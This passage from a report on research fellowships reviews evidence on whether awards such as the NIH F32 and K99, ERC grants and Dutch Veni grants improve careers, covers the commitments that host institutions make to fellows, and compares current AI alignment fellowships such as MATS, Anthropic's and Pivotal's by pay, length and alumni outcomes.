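Nobody in this example learned anything from rejection, yet near-misses lead by nearly as much as in the real data, and they still lead after the deletion. The example is extreme and doesn't match the study perfectly, because the deletion closes half the gap here but closed less than half in the study. Wang and colleagues also found that the people who remained in each group had similar records before the decision, which suggests that the difference in who left was modest. But determination or a good new idea wouldn't appear in those records, and either might decide who carries on after a rejection.

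The researchers looked for changes that might explain an improvement, such as new collaborators, new topics or a move to another institution, but found none that did. Greater effort could still be the cause, but so could traits that the data don't capture.

For a funder that wants more research leads, the departures matter more than the hit rate. The finding on departures is also firmer, because it covers everyone who applied, while the hit rates cover only those who stayed. Even if rejection strengthens some people, it causes others who had looked just as good to leave.

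### The NIH's fellowship for postdocs

The NIH's F32 fellowship comes earlier in a career and is closer to the subject of this report. It supports a postdoc in a mentor's laboratory, but the postdoc has to write a research proposal rather than join a project the mentor has already designed. A two-year fellowship cost about $120,000 at 2018 rates.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used regression discontinuity and found that NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised publications by 20% over the next five years, and that winners later received more NIH money. In a companion study of NIH research grants, the same researchers found a much smaller benefit, which Stavropoulou and Viney summarise as about one extra paper over five years from a $1.7 million grant. A small award may do more for a postdoc with few resources than a large one does for an established scientist who can find other funding.

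In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (2023), Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues tracked people who applied for an F32 fellowship from 1996 to 2008 to see whether they had won an R01 or equivalent grant by 2015. After applicants with poor scores were removed, 20.4% of those who received the fellowship had won such a grant, compared with 12.2% of those who were turned down. When the researchers matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar review scores and, in some versions, similar backgrounds, the gap shrank from about 8 percentage points to between 2.6 and 4.6.

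By those estimates, the NIH gains one additional R01 holder for every 22 to 38 fellowships, at a cost of $2.6 million to $4.6 million. The net cost to science is lower, because most unsuccessful applicants also work as postdocs and are paid from other funds.

Even the lower estimate may be too high. When Heggeness and colleagues used a stricter sample and matched people on review score alone, the effect fell to 1 point and was not statistically significant. An earlier version, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018), put the effect at 4.6 to 6.1 points. The estimate varies enough with the method to warrant caution, though nearly all versions of it suggest some benefit.

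The fellowship also made people more likely to keep applying, cutting the share who never applied for a later NIH research grant by about 7 to 10 percentage points. Veni winners were more likely to apply again too, and most of the K99 holders' lead in R01s came from applying more often. Fellowships may therefore work partly by keeping people in the competition, by giving them confidence, practice at writing proposals or a job from which they can apply.

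### Losers often find other money

The Swiss study gives a rough idea of how often rejected applicants find a substitute for the award. Applicants who narrowly won were 47 percentage points more likely to be abroad in the first year than those who narrowly missed. If nearly all the narrow winners went, about half of those who narrowly missed found another way to go.

Missing out on a Rubicon grant may have done so little harm because postdoctoral jobs are fairly easy to replace. Professors with grants regularly need to hire people, so rejected applicants could take an ordinary postdoc and still apply for a Veni grant later. The Veni programme is the main source of funding for young Dutch scientists who want their own project, so applicants it rejected had fewer alternatives. Applicants who narrowly missed an R01 grant also had few alternatives, and many left the NIH system.

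If this explanation is right, two funders could offer identical fellowships and get very different results. An award in a field with a dozen similar ones will mostly change which funder pays. Evaluators often hide this by excluding unsuccessful applicants who won another award. Stavropoulou and Viney removed 45 unsuccessful applicants who had secured an early-career award from another funder. This makes it easier to interpret the comparison as an award against no award, but it also makes the award look more effective than it is, as similar exclusions did in the ERC study.

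### The funding line is only one place to look

Regression discontinuity covers only borderline applicants, so it can help a funder decide whether to make slightly more or fewer awards. It is much less useful for deciding whether the scheme should exist, because that depends on how awards affect all the winners, and the ERC study found possible gains only among the higher-ranked ones.

Matching can include the top winners and tends to find larger effects than regression discontinuity. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) matched winners of Swiss project grants with losers who had similar traits and review scores. Winners published about one more article a year for three years, and the effect was especially large for younger researchers. Matching might find larger effects because regression discontinuity misses gains higher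 up the ranking, because matching leaves in some of the selection effect, or both.

Comparing winners with losers who have similar scores also can't show what the very best applicants would have done without the award. Nearly all of them win, so there are almost no similar losers to compare them with.

### Funders don't always follow the ranking

NWO funds people in order of their ranking, but the NIH has more discretion. F32 reviewers score each application, then staff at the relevant NIH institute read it and consider how well it fits the institute's priorities. The director or a delegate makes the final decision. Heggeness and colleagues interviewed programme officers at four institutes and checked the records. They found that about one in eight applicants got a decision that didn't match the ranking, ranging from 7% to 21% across funding rounds.

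They concluded that regression discontinuity isn't valid for this fellowship, and that Jacob and Lefgren's estimate is therefore unreliable. They also object that Jacob and Lefgren set funding lines by institute and year, although institutes make their decisions several times a year. Merging a generous round with a tight one puts the line in the wrong place for both.

An evaluator can still estimate an award's effect if funders sometimes use discretion instead of following the funding line. The evaluator compares all applicants just above the line with all those just below it, whether or not they got the money, and divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in award rates. Suppose 80% of applicants just above the line receive the award and 20% of those just below it do. If those above the line are 3 percentage points more likely to become PIs, the award's effect is 3 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2)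 = 5 percentage points. This method is called a fuzzy regression discontinuity, and Wang and colleagues used it for the R01.

The fuzzy version still needs a line set without regard to who the applicants near it are. If an institute first chooses whom it wants and the evaluator then works out the line from the list of winners, the line depends on the staff's preferences. In the worst case, no line separates winners from losers. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,488 applications to a grant competition in Kazakhstan and found that review scores explained little of who won, while closeness to the organisations making the decision mattered most.

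Heggeness and colleagues used matching instead, but staff discretion is a problem for matching too. If two applicants to the same institute had the same score and only one won, staff probably had a reason to prefer the winner. The researchers argue that applicants were so alike that any remaining differences must be minimal, and that the institutes could not see them either. This is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which staff read the full application and may favour people they think will succeed. If staff are good at predicting success, the matched estimate still includes some selection.

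The one-in-eight figure means that a funder who wants a trustworthy evaluation should record every score, the funding cutoff in each round, and the reason for each exception. Without those records, later researchers can't tell a borderline applicant from one the funder favoured. The figure doesn't prove that Jacob and Lefgren were wrong or that matching is right.

### When picking is useful in itself

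A fellowship that only picks future leaders could still be worth paying for if its name, like Sloan's, guides people who can't judge the research themselves. Heggeness and colleagues describe the F32 as a signal to institutions that a young scientist can win funding for their own ideas, and they mention anecdotal reports that high-ranking institutions look for such signals.

The invented pool from the start of this report had 50 strong and 50 weaker applicants, and the committee chose nine strong people and one weaker one. An employer who hired ten people from the pool at random would get five strong ones on average, while one who hired the ten winners would get nine. The fellowship would have put four more strong people into jobs without improving anybody.

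If the employer would have found eight strong people by reading their papers, the award helps it find only one more. Selection therefore adds most when the committee does difficult work that others can't or won't repeat, and those others act on the results.

Near the funding line, an award is a misleading sign of ability. Applicants just above and just below the line are almost equally good, so a university that uses the award to choose between them doesn't hire a better person. The Veni grant raised narrow winners' chances of becoming full professors, but this doesn't show that the Netherlands ended up with more professors, or better ones.

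An award does more harm when people treat not having one as a bad sign. In the invented pool, 41 of the 90 losers were strong. If later panels mark those 41 down for having no award, and they then stop applying, the field loses strong researchers because of one committee's narrow decision. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* argues that some concentration of funding is reasonable because researchers differ in quality, but that the feedback from one award to the next can exaggerate those differences.

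Bol and colleagues question whether funders should keep showing reviewers an applicant's earlier awards. Hiding them would stop reviewers from favouring narrow winners over near-misses, but it would also hide useful information about people who had scored far above the funding cutoff. Their other suggestion, which has fewer drawbacks, is to tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. This costs almost nothing and might persuade near-misses to apply again. Funders could also let near-misses show that result to employers, so that they get some credit for coming close instead of none.

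### The evidence for each scheme

The best-designed studies support a modest version of the claim that fellowships make leaders, which is that some awards help people win later grants, stay in the competition or get a permanent post. There is much less evidence that awards make people better at research, and almost none on whether they make people better at leading a team. The table gives the strongest study design that anyone seems to have applied to each scheme. "Unknown" means that no study separates the effect of the award from the effect of selection.

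| Scheme | Best study design | Apparent award effect |
|---|---|---|
| Markey Scholars | Comparison with top-ranked losers, many of them missing | Perhaps faster tenure and first R01; no more NIH grants |
| Burroughs Wellcome biomedical awards | Matching with rejected applicants | Probably positive, but selection may explain much of it |
| NIH K99/R00 | Unadjusted comparison with rejected applicants | Unknown; holders won far more R01s |
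| NIH F32 fellowship | Matching on review scores; a disputed regression discontinuity | Probably a few points' higher chance of an R01 |
| NIH R01 for new applicants | Fuzzy regression discontinuity | Fewer people leave the NIH system; no gain in research impact among those who stay |
| ERC Starting Grants | Regression discontinuity and difference-in-differences | No clear gain in output near the line; possible gains for top-ranked winners |
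| Dutch Veni grant | Regression discontinuity | More later grants and professorships; no visible gain in output |
| Dutch Rubicon grant | Regression discontinuity | No significant effect on output or staying in research |
| Swiss mobility grant | Regression discontinuity | Better journals and new co-authors; no significant effect on professorships |
| UK Medical Research Council early-career awards | Weighted comparison with losing finalists | More research income; no overall gain in output |
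| Emmy Noether groups | Comparison with rejected applicants, adjusted for some traits | Unknown; holders became professors far more often |
| Heisenberg Fellowship | Comparison with rejected applicants | Unknown; the gap is nearly as large as for Emmy Noether |
| NIH Early Independence Award | Matching with first-time R01 winners | Unknown; holders kept up despite skipping the postdoc |
| Max Planck groups, Whitehead Fellows and Royal Society fellowships | No comparison found | Unknown |
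| Sloan Research Fellowships | Counts of later prizes | Unknown |
| Junior fellow societies | Lists of members and memoirs | Unknown |
| Howard Hughes investigators (established scientists) | Difference-in-differences with weighting | More highly cited papers and newer topics, from money and freedom combined |

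## What host institutions have to promise

Most of the awards compared so far pay someone who works at a host institution. The host controls the building, the department and the legal structure they work in, so it can undo much of what the money was meant to achieve. Many funders therefore ask the host for promises before they pay.

### How a fellow with money can lack independence

A fellow can have her own budget while other people control her space, staff, research topic and time. For example, a biologist might win a five-year fellowship and stay in her old supervisor's department. She can pay a technician but has no room of her own, so the technician works in the supervisor's laboratory and ends up helping with his experiments. University rules don't let her supervise doctoral students. The supervisor thinks of her project as his and plans to continue it when she leaves. The department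 has also given her two courses to teach.

Junior group leaders in Germany often have difficulty with doctoral supervision, and the rules vary between faculties. DFG (2019), in notes for new Emmy Noether group leaders, reports that faculties increasingly let group leaders examine doctorates, but sometimes only as second examiner. A leader without full examination rights can choose a student, pay them and design the project, but still needs a professor to approve the thesis. That professor may want a say in what the student works on.

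*Recht zur Promotionsbetreuung für Nachwuchsgruppenleiter/-innen* (2018), a recommendation from the Gutenberg Nachwuchskolleg, the University of Mainz's college for early-career researchers, argues that group leaders chosen by outside funders such as the DFG and the ERC must be able to supervise the doctorates of their own group members. The recommendation suggests that some faculties did not yet allow this.

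A short contract can also keep a fellow out of larger projects. In its notes, the DFG advises group leaders who want to apply for a collaborative research centre or a graduate school to have funding for two-thirds of the proposed period. For a four-year grant, that is two years and eight months. A leader near the end of an award may need the university to guarantee the rest.

### What three funders ask for

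The K99/R00 involves two hosts, and the NIH asks much more of the second. The first host, where the fellow is still a postdoc, promises facilities and at least 75% of the fellow's time for research and career development. It doesn't have to offer a job afterwards. The second host, the university that hires the fellow, must provide space and keep 75% of the fellow's time free for research throughout the R00. It must also explain how it will help the fellow apply for an R01.

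The NIH also requires a start-up and salary package "equivalent to that provided to a newly hired faculty member" who has no grant, so the university can't use the award to replace its own spending. Suppose a university normally spends $800,000 to set up a new biologist, and the fellow brings the maximum R00 of $747,000. Without the rule, the dean could cut the package to $53,000, and the fellow would be no better off than any other new hire. The rule limits how much a university saves by hiring an R00 holder, though the university still gains the overheads and a colleague who can start work sooner.

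The university must also confirm that the job doesn't depend on the award. NIH staff can review the offer before releasing the money and refuse to start the R00 if they think the university's commitment is inadequate. They suggest discussing the terms before the offer is final, while the university still has a reason to improve them.

The ERC does more to protect the grantee's control over the research. Its grants go to the host institution, and the researcher is legally a third party to the grant agreement. The ERC therefore requires the host and the researcher to sign a separate contract, the supplementary agreement, before the grant begins (ERC, 2026). The host makes an earlier commitment in a letter submitted with the application. In answers to questions about its 2026 calls, the ERC says this letter is binding and must confirm the researcher's independence.

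For the 2027 calls, the ERC gives hosts the text of the letter and makes every item mandatory. The host guarantees that the grantee can use the budget for the project's scientific aims, choose and supervise the team, publish as senior author and apply independently for other funding. It also promises "appropriate space and facilities" and administrative help.

A model contract from ERC (2022) turns these promises into rights for the researcher. Hosts don't have to use it, but the ERC describes it as the minimum that grantees should get. The contract also gives the grantee free access to the results and earlier know-how needed for the project, which makes it harder for a former supervisor at the same institution to withhold them.

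Several of the promises are vague. Nobody defines how much space is appropriate, and grantees must choose their team according to the host's "usual management practices", which may include slow or restrictive hiring rules. If the host breaks the contract, the grantee can sue in a national court, normally in the host's own country, but few researchers who hope for a permanent job at a university will sue it over a laboratory.

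Under its Emmy Noether Programme, the DFG expects the German host to employ the group leader. Applicants can name more than one possible host. They need good scientific reasons to return to the university where they trained, because the DFG associates independence with a new environment. The NIH only encourages K99 holders to move.

An Emmy Noether applicant must submit a contract with the host or a declaration from the future employer. In its guide for applicants, the University of Münster also asks the head of the institute and the dean of the faculty to confirm that the group leader will have a workspace. If a university won't sign the contract, the group leader can set up the group at another university after consulting the DFG, according to *Emmy Noether Program*, a copy of the call on the French funding site Fundit.

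| What the fellow needs | NIH R00 | ERC Starting Grant | Emmy Noether group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 75% for research of any kind | 50% for the funded project | The award pays for the leader's post |
| Space | Space and facilities for the research | "Appropriate" space and facilities | A workspace, which Münster confirms in writing |
| Start-up money | The same as for a new hire without a grant | Not among the required promises | Left to negotiation |
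| Job | Tenure-track or equivalent | For the length of the grant | For the length of the award |
| Staff and students | Rights that come with a faculty post | The grantee chooses and supervises the team | Faculty rules decide who can supervise doctorates |
| Moving | The award follows the fellow from the first host to the second | The host must allow a transfer unless national law prevents it | The applicant can name several hosts |

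The R00 and ERC time requirements differ less than they appear to. An R00 holder has nearly four days a week for research but can spend some of that time on other grants. An ERC grantee must spend two and a half days on the funded project and may do other research for the rest of the week. But an ERC host could fill that other half with teaching without breaking its promise, while an R00 host could use only a quarter of the week.

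The NIH best protects fellows against a host that wants to save money, and the ERC best protects them against a host that wants to direct their research. Only the R00 requires a post that can become permanent. The NIH can insist on this because it releases the money only after the fellow has accepted such a post.

### Did the promises help the Markey Scholars?

The National Research Council interviewed the Markey Scholars and asked whether the trustees' negotiations with universities had protected the Scholars from teaching and administration. Two-thirds reported spending less than 10% of their time on classroom teaching in their first faculty years, but the unsuccessful candidates who stayed in academia had similar teaching loads and did about as much committee work.

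On average, the negotiations made no visible difference. Medical schools need new PIs to win grants, so they may keep teaching light for all of them. Many Scholars also volunteered for committees because they wanted to take part in their departments. And the candidates who agreed to an interview may have had lighter loads than those who didn't.

But a few Scholars did need help. According to the National Research Council, members of the selection committee had to "remind" some department heads that they had promised physicians 75% of their time for research. One Scholar was overloaded with committee work until "the Markey organization stepped in". Such cases would hardly change an average, since freeing a quarter of the working week for five of the 113 Scholars would have raised the average by about 1% of a week.

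The promise of protected time may therefore work like insurance, making no difference to most people but helping a few a lot. It also seems to need an outside enforcer, such as a foundation, which can complain about a department head with little risk. A new professor who complains may annoy a person who will influence the tenure decision.

The trust seems to have done less to protect start-up money. Some Scholars described uncomfortable negotiations in which department heads tried to shrink the package because the Markey award would cover the same costs. The NIH now forbids this. Scholars who stayed at the institution where they had trained reported smaller packages than those who moved. Woitowich and colleagues suggested that smaller packages also explain why K99 holders who stayed progressed more slowly.

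Several Scholars wanted advice on negotiating. Some also thought their departments were getting a "free ride" because the award paid their salaries, and wondered whether departments would have felt more committed if the money had been their own. A host that spends its own money on a fellow has more to lose if the fellow fails or leaves. But requiring a contribution excludes hosts that can't afford one, and may make other hosts choose safer candidates.

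### Start-up packages at Burroughs Wellcome

The Burroughs Wellcome Fund gave its award holders more help with these negotiations. Each year it asked them what their universities had offered. If a new offer was poor compared with the averages, the fund used the figures to press the university for more. This helps because a postdoc negotiates a first faculty job only once, while a dean may negotiate with new hires every year and knows what other people got.

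Other postdocs seem to have wanted similar help. The fund and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute published a free guide to running a laboratory in 2003. By October 2004, its chapter on finding and negotiating a faculty job had 7,380 downloads, the third most after the chapters on winning grants and on managing data and notebooks.

Ionescu-Pioggia and Pion compared award holders' start-up packages with those reported in a national survey of new assistant professors. Holders hired in 2002 received more on average than new professors at either public or private universities, including those in expensive fields. The data didn't allow a statistical test of the difference.

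This is weak evidence that the fund's bargaining worked. Of the award holders with faculty posts in the United States, 64% were at the 25 universities with the most NIH funding, which can probably afford larger packages for everyone. The holders were also strong candidates who might have got good offers without the fund's help.

The figures also don't rule out that universities reduced award holders' packages. Suppose the average new professor gets $500,000, and a university would have offered an award holder $900,000 but deducts $300,000 because of the award. The holder still gets $600,000, which is above average. To detect the deduction, an evaluator would need to know what the same universities offered similar candidates without the award.

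The fund also found that about 60% of holders reached the end of the award with more than $100,000 unspent, a fifth of the total, which suggests that many had enough money. Many had other grants, and start-up packages probably covered some early costs. More time or better students might have helped these holders more than a larger award. The fund responded by giving holders another three or four years to spend the money, which also protected them if their next grant was late.

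The evidence on German hosts is thinner still. DFG (2023) reports a quick poll at a 2015 workshop for Emmy Noether leaders, in which only a minority had got extra money from their host or negotiated a possible extension of their contract beyond the award. The same notes include advice that leaders can raise the question again once they have made themselves useful to the faculty. A leader who has to be useful to a faculty to stay is less free to ignore its interests, though the advice may be realistic.

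### How portability changes the bargain

A fellow's best protection against a broken promise may be the ability to take the grant elsewhere. The ERC lets grantees move their grant to another institution if the project's aims remain achievable. Under the model contract, the old host can object only if national law makes the transfer impossible. By contrast, the NIH makes grants to institutions, and the old institution normally has to give up a grant before a researcher can move it. The R00 is portable mainly when the fellow takes a first faculty job.

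The ERC's model contract also covers practical problems that could make it hard for a grantee to leave. If the ERC asks, the old host must pass on any advance payments that an approved financial report doesn't cover. Grantees can request equipment they bought and used only for the project, in return for paying the part of its cost that the old host has not yet written off. For example, if a €100,000 machine loses its value evenly over five years and the grantee leaves after two, the old host should get €60,000.

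Portability gives a grantee bargaining power even if they never move. Suppose the host receives €300,000 of a five-year grant for its overheads, in equal yearly amounts. After one year, the grantee asks for the second laboratory room the host had promised, which would cost €100,000. If the grantee leaves, the host loses the remaining €240,000, so it is better off providing the room. After four years only €60,000 remains, and the host might prefer to let the grantee go.

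A grantee's threat to leave works only if the host believes it. The grantee needs another offer, and moving can disrupt a family, interrupt experiments and leave doctoral students enrolled at the old university. Many Markey Scholars had several job offers, sometimes more than five. About 40% of the candidates in the weaker comparison group said economic factors had weighed heavily in their decision because they had only one offer and had to take it. A portable grant would therefore probably have helped the Scholars more than these candidates, who may have needed the protection more.

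Portability can also make a host less generous. A university that expects a fellow to leave has less reason to renovate a laboratory that nobody else can use. Repaying the host for equipment reduces this problem, but doesn't cover building work or the time colleagues spend helping the fellow settle in.

Hosts have other reasons to keep their promises. A university that wants to attract more ERC grantees must worry about what its current grantees tell potential applicants. A university that hopes to keep the fellow permanently will want the fellow's group to succeed. These incentives are weakest when a host expects only one fellow, has no permanent post to offer and has already received most of the money.

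Even then, it matters who made the promise. The ERC asks the host's legal representative to sign the letter, but a department head usually assigns rooms and teaching. That person may not have agreed to the promise and may have no space to offer. The NIH avoids this problem by requiring a letter from the head of the hiring department, and Münster avoids it by asking the institute and the faculty to confirm the workspace.

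### Who plays the host in AI safety?

An AI safety fellow may not need a university host. The NIH accepts some non-profits and companies as R00 hosts. It looks at the nature of the job and whether the holder can do independent research and apply for major grants. It also expects suitable facilities and a history of outside research funding. Some AI safety organisations could probably meet a similar standard, although young ones would struggle to show much funding history.

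A university employs researchers, gives them workspace and equipment, and manages their grants, but AI safety researchers may get these things from separate organisations. UKRO's *Further Clarification*, from a British advice office for EU research funding, explains that several institutions can also each employ an ERC grantee for part of the project, but only one can be the official host. That host has to commit itself to the grantee. An AI safety researcher with a grant from one organisation and a desk at another may have no institution that has made such a commitment.

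**Employers** include AI companies, universities and non-profit research groups such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research. A company can offer a salary, experienced colleagues and far more computing power than most universities can. But it usually sets the broad agenda and can decide what its staff publish. American employment contracts also rarely promise a job for a fixed number of years. A researcher may lead a team at a company with great freedom, but generally at a manager's discretion rather than by contract.

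**Fiscal sponsors** are charities that hold money and sign contracts for a project that isn't a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities and Ashgro have done this for AI safety projects. In the fullest version, the sponsor employs the project's staff, owns its equipment and takes a percentage of its income. The project leader normally chooses the research and can raise money through the sponsor, much as an ERC grantee can apply independently for other funding. The sponsor's board keeps final legal control because the charity is responsible for how the money is spent.

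Sponsors' agreements with individual projects are mostly private, so their terms are hard to compare. The agreements usually continue until one side gives notice, and often let the project move to another charity with its remaining funds. Projects sometimes need this form of portability. For example, Effective Ventures, a charity that legally housed several projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, announced in 2023 that it would spin them all off.

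**Shared offices** such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI have given space and colleagues to researchers from many organisations. For someone who needs only a laptop and rented computing power, a desk there can replace much of what a biologist gets from a department. But a desk is easier to take away than a laboratory, and the office has no duty to pay the researcher or help them find their next job.

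Computing is the closest equivalent in AI alignment to laboratory equipment. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened a computing cluster to outside researchers in 2023, and some funders pay for cloud computing directly. A long-term promise of computing is hard to write because the amount needed for useful experiments can change within a year. For the same reason, the ERC's wording of "appropriate" facilities would be even vaguer for computing than for biology. A fixed sum of money at least lets the fellow choose what to rent.

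No AI safety funder seems to routinely make hosts sign a list of promises like the ERC's, though individual grant agreements may contain some of them. Without such a list, a fellow has to negotiate separately with each organisation, usually not knowing what others have obtained.

Research groups can face this problem at universities too. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked on risks from AI, among other subjects. By its own account, the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds from 2020, and later decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. It closed in April 2024. An ERC grantee in the same position could have cited written rights to build a team and apply for money, or moved the grant to another host.

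### Promises with no counterpart

The clearest gap is the lack of a permanent post. A non-profit that depends on a few donors can't credibly promise a job for life. A company may have the money but can close a team when its priorities change. At most, either can realistically offer a contract for several years, a deadline for deciding on renewal, and enough money set aside to pay the fellow through the notice period.

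Independent organisations also have no supply of doctoral students. A professor can recruit students who expect to stay for several years and whom the university may partly fund. AI safety training programmes supply junior researchers only for months, and a leader who wants to keep them must find money for their salaries. Only universities can award doctorates, so a research lead outside one who wants to supervise doctoral students needs an agreement with a university. German group leaders without full examining rights are in much the same position.

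Even at a university, a host's promise that fellows can supervise doctoral students doesn't guarantee that any will come. Several physicians among the Markey Scholars said they had trouble attracting good graduate students because they worked in medical departments.

The NIH's rule on start-up packages would also be hard to copy. It works because universities regularly hire assistant professors, so NIH staff can compare a fellow's package with the usual one. A ten-person non-profit may never have hired a research lead. An AI safety funder could instead set the minimum itself, such as a salary, a computing budget and one full-time colleague whom the fellow chooses. The host would then know what it had to provide, and the fellow would have clear grounds for complaint if it didn't.

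## What alignment fellowships offer today

Someone who wants to lead alignment research can apply for several well-funded fellowships, but the best-known ones last less than six months and pair each fellow with a mentor. MATS and Pivotal specialise in training new AI safety researchers, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly build AI models and run fellowships as well. A few longer awards are more like academic fellowships.

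### Pay and computing

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (from January 2027) | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical research, $8,000 for other work |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week in 2026 | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Monthly, amount not announced | Credits for using OpenAI's models |
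| Pivotal (summer 2026) | 9 weeks | £6,000 in total, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus meals, travel and help with housing | Included; at least £2,500 in the previous round |

These terms change quickly. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered a ten-week fellowship with a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. For the next cohort, it raised the stipend by 28% and doubled the computing budget for technical fellows. The Pivotal terms come from *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026), but a newer call from Tobias H is for a 15-week fellowship starting January 18.

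Fellows get generous funding for their own work. Over a full year, the stipend Anthropic advertised for its 2026 security fellows would come to about $200,000, twice the highest salary cap for the K99. The computing budget for a technical MATS fellow would be as much as $192,000, while K99 holders get $20,000 to $50,000 a year for research costs.

None of the four programmes lists a budget for staff. Anthropic covers "other research expenses", and OpenAI offers other resources "as appropriate", so a fellow might pay for some outside help. Hiring a colleague would make little sense anyway, because finding one could take most of the fellowship.

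### Who chooses the question?

In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. This gives fellows practice judging ideas and turning one into a study, but less practice finding their own research questions.

MATS says applicants apply to "streams", each with one or more mentors who share a research agenda. Fellows may have a good deal of freedom within that agenda. MATS's *Program Overview* for winter 2024–25 says that fellows spent one or two hours a week with their mentor and usually chose a direction with them. After about a month, each fellow wrote a plan explaining which danger from AI the project addressed, how the work would help and what it would produce. MATS expected fellows to develop their own direction as the programme went on.

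Pivotal fellows keep ownership of their research. They meet their mentor every week, and a research manager helps them narrow the project and deal with obstacles. Häberli and colleagues tell applicants that a good match with a mentor can matter more than their background.

OpenAI (2026) says its fellowship supports "independent safety and alignment research". "Independent" may mainly mean outside the company, since the fellows are external researchers but work closely with OpenAI mentors. OpenAI also lists priority areas, such as safety evaluation and oversight of AI agents, and expects a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

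OpenAI gives its fellows no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. This rules out some questions about how the companies train their models, but it makes a project easier to continue elsewhere.

### Extensions

MATS and Pivotal let many fellows extend their fellowships. MATS now offers a further 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month (about $92,000 a year), with continued mentorship and computing. A fellow who gets the longest extension has about 15 months in all, enough time for a substantial project.

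The extension used to last four months and required more independence to enter. For an earlier cohort, MATS based admission largely on a mentor's endorsement and whether the fellow had secured outside funding, and it expected fellows to work with "high autonomy". MATS now funds fellows itself, which is safer for them, but they no longer have to persuade a funder to back their project, as R01 applicants must do on a larger scale.

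More than 80% of the fellows who apply for the MATS extension now get it. In an earlier round, MATS reported that 75 of 98 researchers were continuing, or 77% of the whole cohort. The newer figure leaves out fellows who didn't apply, so the two figures don't show that continuing has become more common.

Pivotal's figures have the same problem. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* says about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. A listing by Harvard's careers service says 70% of those who applied for extensions continued. If the listing is right and some fellows didn't apply, fewer than 70% of the cohort continued. Häberli and colleagues put the acceptance rate for extensions in the following cohort at about 90%.

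Anthropic says the fellowship may be extended but doesn't say for how long. It tells applicants that strong fellows may get job offers, but that offers aren't guaranteed. OpenAI's announcement includes nothing about what happens after February 2027.

### What the alumni figures count

MATS has the longest record, with 631 alumni. It reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That share would count an intern and the head of a research group equally, so it shows that people stay in the field but not how many become research leads.

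An earlier survey shows how much such figures can depend on who replies. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46%. Of these, 78% were working or interning on alignment, or researching it independently. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were.

MATS reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active, which is the closest it comes to counting research leads. One is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. The share of alumni who became research leads could be lower than 10%, because a co-founder may run the business rather than the research, or higher, because the figure leaves out alumni who lead teams in existing organisations.

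MATS's publication figures don't identify research leads either. MATS found that 75% of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension had published results "in some form", counting forum posts and code as well as papers. Someone can publish in any of these ways while working entirely on a mentor's idea.

Anthropic now says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Several websites repeat higher figures, that over 80% of the first fellows produced papers and over 40% joined the company. In its advert for 2026 security fellows, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had "produced papers" and over 40% had received a job offer, which some may have turned down. In a later version of the advert, which appears in University of Chicago's *Anthropic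 Fellows Program*, the 80% refers to just one earlier cohort.

The fall from 80% to 65% could be because recent fellows have had less time to publish. Suppose 80% of 150 earlier fellows have published, but only ten of 50 recent fellows have. The total is then 130 out of 200, or 65%. The simplest count of K99 holders who reached the second phase understated success in the same way.

Pivotal gives no percentages for its 129 alumni. Häberli and colleagues list places where fellows went, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and say that a handful founded organisations. The list also includes Anthropic's fellowship, so some fellows went from one junior fellowship to another. OpenAI's fellowship is a pilot and has no alumni yet.

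All of these people were also selected before they were trained. Pivotal accepts about 3% of its applicants, so its alumni would probably have done well anyway. MATS asked alumni what they would have done without the programme, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and alumni who liked the programme may have been more likely to reply.

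### Longer awards

One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that working on short-term grants had been too stressful. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, offers longer-term funding through its Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship. The fellowship pays $80,000 a year for up to three years, plus a $10,000 fund for costs such as travel and computing, according to the University at Albany's *The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

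The fellow needs a mentor, typically a professor, at the host institution. Harvard's page *Future of Life Institute* adds that the mentor must commit in writing to supporting the fellow's research, and that fellows and hosts can be anywhere in the world. Albany listed a deadline of January 5, 2026, so fellows chosen in that round could have funding into 2029. Applicants would need to check whether the institute plans another round.

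This award is most like the K99's supervised phase without the R00 that follows. Its three years give a fellow time to develop an agenda, and the Harvard Society of Fellows offers no longer term. But its $10,000 won't pay for an assistant, and the fellow has no independent funding to bring to a new employer.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has also funded early-career academics through its AI2050 programme, as recently as 2025. Some of these academics work on AI safety. Like a Sloan Fellowship, this kind of award mainly helps people who already have an academic post.

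Some alignment researchers have taken the ordinary academic route. Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko each lead a group whose work includes AI safety at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Alignment researchers can also apply to general schemes such as the ERC Starting Grant, but they have to convince a panel from a wider field. The NIH's K99 is much less useful to them because the NIH funds biomedical research.

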